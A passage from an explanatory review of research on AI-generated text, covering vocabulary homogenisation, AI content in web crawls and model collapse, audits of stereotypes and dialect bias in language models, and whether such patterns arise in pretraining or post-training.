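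Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Newer models used the word less, and speakers may have avoided it because it had come to sound like ChatGPT. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. A habit that people can recognise may therefore fade, but most of what the similarity scores measure is harder to notice than a single odd verb.

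### From the web back into the models

AI-written text also ends up in pretraining data, because it accumulates on the web that developers crawl. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology, and those may not be typical.

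Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated a much higher share, about 24% of pages in August 2026. They used the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second one for English, and corrected for each detector's errors. Covering more languages can't explain the difference, since they found that AI text was more common in English. The correction probably explains much of it, because a detector that misses many AI-written pages undercounts them. The accuracy of the higher figure therefore depends on how well they estimated the number of missed pages.

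The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small-business, club and personal sites. These are also the most likely to mention a local dish or use a turn of phrase that appears nowhere else.

Training on such text can make rare forms rarer. In the Dolma example, "colour" accounts for 22.7% of the uses of the two spellings. If a model learns that share exactly and generates text at a temperature of 0.5, it writes "colour" 7.9% of the time. A second model trained only on this output learns the 7.9% share and, at the same temperature, writes "colour" 0.7% of the time. The table shows the share of "colour" in each successive training corpus, depending on how much of the corpus the previous model wrote.

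| Training corpus | All generated | Half generated | 24% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (all human) | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Second | 7.9% | 15.3% | 19.2% |
| Third | 0.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Fourth | under 0.01% | 12.4% | 18.4% |

Human text prevents the collapse because it brings in "colour" at the original rate every time. If half of each corpus is human, that half alone keeps the share in the corpus above 11%. The share falls further in the models' own output. At the same temperature, the fourth model in the middle column would write "colour" only 2% of the time.

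Rare forms can disappear by chance, even when sampling is unbiased. If 1% of texts use a certain word, a random sample of 100 texts will not include the word 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a sample can't learn the word or pass it on. Real corpora are so large that only very rare items are at risk, but those items make up the long tail.

This loss over successive models is called model collapse, which is easy to confuse with mode collapse, the narrowing within one model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites the best-known paper on it, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and others published in *Nature* in 2024. Real training is less extreme than the example above, because developers filter what they crawl, combine it with older text, and don't replace a whole corpus with one model's output. But they also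 add generated text deliberately, as in the post-training datasets that other models wrote.

Human text works as an anchor only if it stays independent of the models, and the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied suggest that it is no longer entirely independent. If people in Leeds start to write "color" because their assistant does, the human-written part of the corpus drifts too. Developers can still use crawls from before late 2022, which contain almost no generated text, but those crawls have none of what people have written since.

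## Which stereotypes do audits find in generated text?

A model that repeatedly generates the same story also repeatedly puts the same people in the same roles, such as Marisol as the hospital cleaner. Most audits of these patterns use one of four designs.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sentences | The probability of the same claim about two groups | Whether the model would ever write the claim |
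| Ambiguous questions | Which group the model picks when the text doesn't say | Stereotypes in text that the model writes freely |
| Stories and personas | The traits and roles that go with each group over thousands of texts | Groups that hardly ever appear |
| Decisions | Verdicts on people who differ only in name or dialect | Why the verdicts differ |

### Scoring a pair of sentences

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two test sets from the early 2020s, use the probabilities a model assigns to given text instead of text it generates. In the simplest version of this method, the auditor takes a stereotype such as "Boys are good at math", replaces the group with another, and checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability.

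Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, show how this can go wrong. In the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability per token of "are good at math" was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls". The usual score is the difference:

−3.15 − (−2.82) = −0.33

A negative score means that the model links the phrase with girls, which would reverse the stereotype. But when the researchers changed "good" to "bad", the score was

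−3.26 − (−2.78) = −0.48

By this measure, the model considers girls both good and bad at maths. In fact it just gives both phrases more probability after "Girls". To cancel that out, the researchers subtract one score from the other:

−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

The result is positive, so "good at math", compared with "bad at math", goes better with boys. The usual score had the direction wrong.

The stereotype is also weak. If the model had to choose between the two phrases, these scores would give "good" a probability of about 53% after "Boys" and 49% after "Girls". The researchers' other measure, mutual information, is about 0.001 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the group fully determined the phrase.

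The same contradiction affected 17–30% of the stereotypes tested, depending on the model and language. StereoSet paired stereotypes with counter-stereotypes, but many later tests did not include that comparison.

Some test items are themselves flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and others warn against confusing claims about Norwegians with claims about fish, a critique cited in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Stepanova and colleagues revised an existing test set by having models write paraphrases and opposites for each stereotype. Native speakers of four languages accepted more than 90% of both. However, the method can't handle a sentence like "Working women can't be good mothers", because replacing "women" with "men" would require changing "mothers" too. Such restrictions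 left 158 to 194 of the original 304 stereotypes, depending on the language.

The probabilities a model assigns may also differ from the text it generates. Stepanova and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite research in which probabilities revealed a model's simple knowledge of the world better than direct questions did. That is a reasonable defence of using probabilities to audit open models, but companies often restrict access to the probabilities of commercial models, so auditors usually have to rely on outputs.

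### Questions that leading models now pass

BBQ, a question-answering test, includes passages that leave the answer open. Suppose that in one passage an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old both phone a help desk, and the question is which of them couldn't use the app. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Another version of the passage adds the missing fact, so a model can't do well by always declining to choose.

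*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ. A test on which the leading models make almost no mistakes can't show much about how they differ, or about how they respond to prompts that aren't designed to elicit stereotypes.

Passing a standard bias test doesn't rule out bias elsewhere. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises research by Bai and others on models such as GPT-4, which showed little or no bias on standard tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes. The same models showed significant bias in every category of an indirect test, most of all on race. In that test, adapted from a method in psychology, the model assigns words from a list to one of two groups.

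At a low temperature, a model with a slight preference can give the same answer to a forced choice every time, so forced-choice tests establish the direction of a bias better than its strength. A slight preference could still matter in software that ranks job applicants, which forces the same kind of choice.

### Half a million stories from 2023

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues studied whom models wrote about when the prompts didn't mention race, gender or sexuality. In late 2023, they had ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 each write 100,000 short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. The results include the effects of post-training because they used the versions offered to consumers, although they call them "base models".

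Half the prompts involved no difference in power, such as one about a student who excels in science. The other half had a stronger and a weaker role, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names and took gender from pronouns and titles. For the neutral prompts, they calculated

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

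White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and setting, and had a median ratio of 1.25 to 1.34. The median for every other racial group was below 1, meaning that these models included them less often than population figures would predict. The lowest median was 0.22, for people with Middle Eastern or North African names in stories about work. Characters with non-binary pronouns were also underrepresented, with a ratio of 0.10.

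Minorities appeared more often when a story needed someone in difficulty. The table shows how often some names came up in the school stories.

| Name | Neutral prompts | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

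In the generated stories, Maria was the struggling student 37 times as often as the star student. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her first language.

The researchers also compared roles across whole groups:

subordination ratio = group's share of weaker roles ÷ group's share of stronger roles

The ratios varied widely by setting. Asian women had a ratio of 0.45 at school, where they were more often the star, and 3.75 at work. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school. White women were mostly the stars at school (0.25), and White men mostly had the stronger roles at work (0.69).

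The study's ratios for whole groups are a better guide to the size of the problem than its headline, that models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minorities. The largest ratios come from names strongly tied to one group, some of which almost never appear in the stronger role. A short version of the study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025), reports that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once, so a second star called Juan would have halved the ratio. The name counts also partly measure repetition, since all of Amari's appearances as a star came from PaLM 2, which used that name repeatedly.

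### When the stereotype is a compliment

In the same stories, Priya was a new or junior employee 490 times and never the senior one. One story describes her as grateful to John and quick to learn. Shieh and colleagues think this reflects the stereotype that Asian women are good followers.

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find stereotypes without a list of bad words. They had models describe people from different groups, then looked for the words that distinguish a "marked" group from the one that society treats as the default. If a model often called Black women "resilient" but rarely used the word for white men, the method would flag the word, even though it is praise. Such praise is a problem because it treats resilience as a trait of the group, and the model's stories would tend to give Black women a hardship to overcome.

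Such descriptions can also make a group's members seem alike. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans varied less than its texts about White Americans. Its texts about women also varied less than its texts about men, but only slightly.

The same kind of praise appears in generated text about older people. The quotation in the title of *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) compliments Margaret but treats her eagerness as surprising in an older person. The study calls this benevolent ageism.

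### What audits of newer models find

StereoTales covers 23 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt asked for a story and fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a high income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest. Other models then extracted the character's attributes, such as age, religion and job, from each of about 650,000 stories.

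For each pair of characteristics, Le Jeune and colleagues calculated

lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt specifies A ÷ share with trait B overall

If 2% of all characters are Jewish but 5% of high-income characters are, the association has a lift of 2.5. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then had 247 people in Britain rate whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

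Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters considered harmful. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, 12 tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance, and 10 tended to make high-earning characters Jewish. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

A stereotype can have a high lift even when most stories don't contain it. In the example above, 95% of the high earners are not Jewish. The raters were 90% White and all lived in one country, so they probably missed some stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

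More capable models did no better, and models that users rated more highly tended slightly to produce more harmful associations. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models invent 120,000 people and measured how strongly the people's characteristics were associated with each other. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini were among the most biased models, and the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the least. This may be because newer models write more consistent characters, which would strengthen harmless associations too, but neither study tests this.

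The audits differ in design, so it is hard to tell whether the patterns Shieh and colleagues found have weakened. StereoTales specifies a characteristic in every prompt, so it can't show whom a model leaves out when free to choose. Some newer models may also avoid assigning a gender. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in AI-written animal stories, cites earlier work by Gillespie in which leading models often gave an ambiguous character no gender. This prevents a gender stereotype in the story but leaves pronoun-based audits with less to count.

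Gender stereotypes can return when a prompt specifies a gender. According to *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), bedtime stories requested for a son gave characters more agency, while those requested for a daughter emphasized warmth and relationships more.

### Judging people by how they write

Job applicants rarely state their race in a cover letter, but their writing may suggest it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics experiment in which people hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American Language (their term is African American English) and the same tweets reworded in standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up".

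They then measured how likely the models were to continue "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A separate test used tweets whose content differed between the two varieties, and the published results combine both tests.

The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, which go back to 1933. But when the prompt explicitly named African Americans, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Larger models showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

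The bias also affected decisions. With a tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American Language and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In first-degree murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Courts don't decide cases this way, and a model that convicts most defendants based on a tweet isn't really weighing evidence. But a screening tool that reads applicants' posts could have the same bias.

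One objection is that the standard versions are also tidier, with "cus" changed to "because". The researchers therefore tested deliberately noisy text and another dialect, Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against errors or dialects couldn't adequately explain the results.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used text that is less open to this objection. They took Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects and paired them with translations into standard German, so both versions were encyclopedia prose. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, assigned adjectives to the two writers. The score for a trait such as "uneducated" was

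bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated" + share of the standard writer's that mean "educated" − 1

If both shares are 80%, the bias is 0.6. A random assignment gives 0, and a perfect match with the stereotype gives 1.

All ten models showed significant bias in both the adjective test and their recommendations, such as which writer should apply for farm work and which for a job as a psychiatrist. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier, but in the adjective test the models linked them with unfriendly words. In the recommendations, the models followed the human stereotype even on friendliness, so the same model can seem to show opposite stereotypes in different tests.

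### Do the dialect results hold up?

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on Hofmann and colleagues' matched tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap in ratings between the two versions of the tweets as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

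When the models rated tweets one at a time, the bias was mostly small to moderate. It was largest for traits closely tied to language, such as being articulate (0.59 to 0.69), and negligible for determination. When the models saw both versions of a tweet together, the gaps grew, by about 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants may therefore get a more biased judgement than one who asks it to score them separately.

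Hofmann and colleagues found that naming the group made models' associations more positive, but Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side comparisons. Bui and colleagues found the same with German dialects. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the later researchers named a dialect. Developers have probably put more effort into preventing insults to Black people than into preventing bias against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

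Smaller tests give mixed results. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku read 15 sentences, each in an African American Language version and a standard version, and chose whether the writer was a janitor or a software engineer. It chose janitor for 14 of the African American Language versions and split eight to seven on the standard versions. The study describes the differences on this task as small overall, and 15 sentences are too few for a firm conclusion.

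*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) is much larger, with 3,000 real complaints to an American consumer agency. Models rewrote each complaint in 36 ways to suggest a different age, education, income and type of neighbourhood, while keeping the facts the same. The researchers set aside 1,000 complaints for a single final test, which prevents them from adjusting the analysis until it gives a striking result. But a model told to sound poor or rural may write a caricature, so the rewritten complaints could contain stereotypes before any decision is made about them.

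### Do stereotypes travel between languages?

Most of these tests were first written in English, with American social groups in mind. MBBQ has since extended BBQ to Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and SeeGULL Multilingual covers stereotypes in 20 languages. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) translates stereotypes from 37 regions into 16 languages and reports significant differences between models and between languages.

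Translation makes the items comparable, but a stereotype from one country may mean little in another. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) instead takes 12,000 items from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. These items preserve local references, but they differ between languages, so a gap in results between two languages can't be attributed to language alone.

Some stereotypes cross from one language to another. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, call this "stereotype leakage". In StereoTales, the links between women and administrative jobs and between disability and poverty appeared in all ten languages.

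Most harmful associations were limited to some languages, and about half of those a model produced appeared in only one or two. The stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Those in French, Italian and Dutch had many stereotypes in common, although the languages come from two families. Models also tended to produce more harmful associations about groups that are minorities where the prompt's language is spoken. A company that tests its model only in English would miss the associations that appear only in other languages.

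The true overlap may be larger than these counts suggest. Each model wrote just 36 stories per characteristic in each language, so a weak association could reach statistical significance in Italian and narrowly miss it in French. Still, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier tests and likewise finds no single pattern across languages, so models evidently do more than translate a fixed set of American stereotypes.

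### The corpus, the model and the patients

A model can reproduce its training text faithfully and still be wrong about the world. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined this with diseases, because official statistics record who has them. For each disease, the study ranked American racial and gender groups by how often the group's name appeared near the disease's name in The Pile, by how strongly a model associated the two, and by how common the disease is in that group. It then compared the three rankings.

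To get the model's ranking, they scored sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America" in ten wordings. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a corpus mentions a disease most often with White people, then Black people, then Asian people, but the disease is most common among Black people, then Asian people, then White people. Only the Black–Asian pair is in the same order in both rankings, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A model that ranked the groups as the corpus does would have a τ of 1 with the corpus ranking and −0.33 with the ranking by actual prevalence.

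Chen and colleagues found that models' disease associations followed the corpus, whatever the models' size or architecture, but differed substantially from actual rates of disease. They compared the associations with actual rates for only 15 of the 89 diseases, because reliable figures for the rest were hard to find.

Some of the mismatch may come from the method. The researchers searched for words within 50 to 250 tokens of each other and had no practical way at this scale to tell "white" people from "white blood cells". Udagawa and colleagues have since trained a small model to make such distinctions, for example between Asian visitors and Asian cuisine.

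The test sentence is also a poor match for the statistics. Suppose a disease affects 8% of White Americans and 12% of Black Americans. Since White Americans are about 60% of the population and Black Americans about 13%, there would be about three White patients for every Black patient. "Patients are usually White" would be true, but the model would be marked wrong because Black Americans rank first by rate.

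Better statistics would fix that problem but wouldn't settle what a model should aim for. A medical assistant ought to match the real rates, but a story generator that matched labour statistics would still make Marisol a cleaner far more often than a surgeon.

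## Do these patterns come from pretraining or from later training?

Suppose a model keeps writing "she" for nurses. A researcher can count how often "nurse" and "she" appear together in the pretraining corpus. Much of the evidence linking outputs to a corpus consists of such counts, including those of dishes and clothes in Dolma and diseases in The Pile. But a correlation between the counts and the model's outputs could also come from something else that varies with the corpus. For example, the people and models that write post-training data probably call most nurses "she" too.

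Researchers can find out when a pattern appears by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers save during training. If the pattern is present before post-training begins, post-training didn't create it. To find out which text did, researchers can train several models that differ only in their data, for example with and without Reddit, but removing Reddit changes the subjects, the tone and the writers all at once. The strongest test is to edit only the suspected feature, such as the pronouns in pages that mention nurses, then retrain the model and see whether the pattern weakens. Few groups have done this because it requires the original data and a lot of computing.

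### Models learn stereotypes early

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 checkpoints of small open models on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most steeply within the first 6.82% of pretraining and changed little after that, even during post-training. In a separate run that started from the same weights and saved more early checkpoints, the score rose from 46% to 58% in the first 20,000 steps, about 1% of a full run. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B, an older open model, also picked up stereotypes early.

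The score rose as the models got better at predicting the last word of a passage. That alone is weak evidence of a common cause, because many things improve early in training. Yahia and colleagues therefore checked whether the particular stereotypes a model favoured were the ones its corpus supported. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

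PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles that rate. Words counted as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other.

One test item calls Italy "full of lazy people", and its counterpart replaces "lazy" with "diligent". Suppose a corpus contains "lazy" 100,000 times and "diligent" 20,000 times, and that 400 mentions of Italy have "lazy" nearby while 40 have "diligent" (all invented figures). "Lazy" is ten times as common near Italy, but it is also five times as common everywhere. The difference in PMI corrects for that:

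log₂(400 ÷ 100,000) − log₂(40 ÷ 20,000) = log₂ 2 = 1

This corpus links Italy with "lazy" twice as strongly as with "diligent".

Across the test items, a larger difference in pointwise mutual information (PMI) tended to go with a stronger preference for the stereotype, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This relation was absent in the untrained models but statistically significant from training step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. Post-training left it largely intact in OLMo 2.

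Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three families of models. They added noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original internal state at one word and layer, and measured how much of the preference came back:

share recovered = (restored − corrupted) ÷ (original − corrupted)

If the noise lowered the preference from 0.10 to 0.02, and restoring one state raised it to 0.08, that state would account for 0.06/0.08, or 75%, of the loss. Transplanting states from a base model into its post-trained version, or the reverse, recovered about as much as restoring the model's own states. Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal representation of these stereotypes mostly unchanged.

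Post-training slightly changed the models' preference for occupational stereotypes, making it 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

These results concern the probabilities that models assign to prewritten sentences. A stereotype that post-training has suppressed in ordinary answers could still affect those probabilities, just as Hofmann and colleagues found hidden dialect prejudice in GPT-4 even though it described African Americans positively.

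### Changing the data

If stereotypes come from the corpus, a different corpus should change them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data, and the effects were inconsistent. On StereoSet, the model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and the one trained only on DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus, scored 61.9%, but a mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%, higher than either. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of pages by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

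Some of this is probably chance. The study also included ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Their overall scores had a standard deviation of about one point. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the highest and lowest copies were 19 points apart, a difference of only 14 of the 72 sentence pairs. With one model per recipe, a difference of a point or two can't be attributed to the recipe. The recipes also consist largely of English web text, so they may contain much the same stereotypes.

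Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues got a clearer answer from a more targeted experiment in *Rewriting History* (2025). They took a checkpoint from early in OLMo 2's pretraining, edited the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training with everything else unchanged. They compared the result with repeated runs on the unedited text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

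To measure gender bias, the researchers gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun meant. They picked out professions for which the model answered correctly when the pronoun fit the stereotype and incorrectly when it did not. In every document in that stretch of the training data that mentioned one of these professions, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the opposite gender. Retraining on the edited text reduced the bias in both the 1B and 7B models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

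The edit was crude because it changed pronouns whether or not they referred to the person with the job. It still reduced the bias, which is good evidence that pronouns near a profession help cause it. But the retraining covered only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, near the start of pretraining, so later text with the usual pronouns could restore the bias.

The same study suggests that co-occurrence is only part of the cause, at least for facts. It took facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, such as the capital of France, and replaced the documents in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing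 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

Documents about France that never mention Paris apparently help a model learn that Paris is its capital. The model may also combine information across documents or draw on text from earlier in training. If stereotypes work the same way, deleting every page that puts "nurse" next to "she" would weaken the association but not remove it. An audit that counts only direct co-occurrences would also miss some of the text that contributes to the association.

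### Does post-training override what came before?

One way to find out is to vary the pretraining data and keep post-training the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI. Models trained on more positive portrayals of AI remained better behaved than the baseline after fine-tuning and DPO. Good behavior is a different trait from a national or gender stereotype, but the result shows that an effect of pretraining text can survive full post-training.

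In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, including the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with 10% mortality. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

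"Pretraining" here includes architecture and size as well as the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. The study also shows how much later training can matter. One test measured how much a conclusion's believability affects judgements of whether an argument is valid. On part of that test, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. If pretraining determined the direction of the bias, as Itzhak and colleagues believe, the bias barely showed until fine-tuning brought it out.

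### The case that sameness starts in pretraining

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave four open models the 100 open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used. Each model answered each prompt 50 times after every stage of post-training. The table shows the average similarity between answers to the same prompt.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
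|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most of the sameness was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers at each stage. Either fine-tuning had narrowed the answers, or it had exposed a tendency that the base model already had.

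To separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, the researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format ("X is a Y") but avoided the five test topics, which included time. Even so, the model's metaphors often repeated the same images. In a version that updated all the model's weights, 57% of its metaphors about time used a river.

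They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. Adding a river metaphor raised the share of river metaphors from 57% to 90%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich lowered that share to 39%, but the model never made the sandwich comparison. In the other topics too, one extra example could make an already common image much more common, but an image that had ranked sixth reached at most 12%, and the model didn't adopt any of the food metaphors.

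Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their results don't quite support the second claim, because the model did pick up a preference for the sandwich when the data included five to seven copies. Those copies made up less than 1% of the training examples, so fine-tuning can introduce an unusual new preference with fairly few repeated examples. Training also made about 14 passes through the data, so even a single copy was used more than once.

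Their other evidence comes from base models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. The other topics converged less. For hope, each model's most common image accounted for about a third of its answers.

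Like the Melbourne parent's question, "Here is a metaphor" could appear in many kinds of text, such as a poem, a joke or a school worksheet. The cheerful opening makes it much more likely that the text is an assistant's reply, and those replies often use metaphors about rivers and thieves. Post-training may have a similar effect by making the model treat every prompt as the start of an assistant's reply. The base model's variety would then come partly from the range of texts that a prompt could begin.

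The prompt can also make clichés more likely. When it included three well-known metaphors on other subjects, 82% of the completions about time used a river metaphor. When it included three less conventional metaphors, 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 different images.

The 87% has another possible explanation. All three base models are newer than ChatGPT, so their corpora probably contain many chatbot replies that start like this one. Some of the sameness in these base models could therefore come from the post-training of earlier models, whose replies ended up on the web. Fortier and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it was trained on more text of this kind. Stereotypes are easier to trace to pretraining, because Pythia learned them from The Pile, which was published two years before ChatGPT.

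Counting metaphors in the corpus won't settle the question either. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining corpus did not by itself predict which answers models converged on. They leave open what other factors determine those answers.

### The case that later training narrows the answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 12 post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B with the base model instead of the first fine-tuned one, on 15 tasks ranging from summarising news to writing stories. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance in meaning between the answers (1 minus their cosine similarity).

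| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. Think was trained on 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The researchers therefore attribute the difference at the fine-tuning stage to the breadth of the data. DPO then removed far more diversity from Instruct, which had more left, and the two models ended up almost equally diverse.

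The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, and the 38% is the net loss after both rounds. In the second round, the model regained a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost in the first. That is hard to explain if fine-tuning only reveals fixed preferences from pretraining. The choice of fine-tuning data evidently affects how narrow the answers become, and broader data can undo some of the narrowing.

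Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers more alike. But the resulting RL-Zero models were less useful. They solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's, but an automated judge preferred them only about half the time. Stories by Think and Instruct won more than 97% of such comparisons, although their diversity fell by 63%.

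Some of the lost diversity was also worthless, since a base model that gives eight different wrong answers to a sum counts as very diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six tasks using only correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct solutions. On a test of following precise instructions, the figure was 83%. Metaphors and political opinions can't be separated this way because there are no wrong answers to remove.

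Think lost the most diversity on PRISM (78%), a collection of prompts about values and disputed subjects, and on TruthfulQA (79%), a set of questions about common misconceptions. Less variety in answers about misconceptions may be an improvement if the answers converge on the truth. The result for PRISM is more worrying, and Karouzos and colleagues argue that answers from two teacher models can't represent the range of views its prompts require.

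However, a model that gives the same summary of several views 16 times would also score very low. In an automated check, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other on balance, which could mean that different views remained or that the model was inconsistent. Instruct's answers became more alike in wording and position. The measurements don't show which views disappeared.

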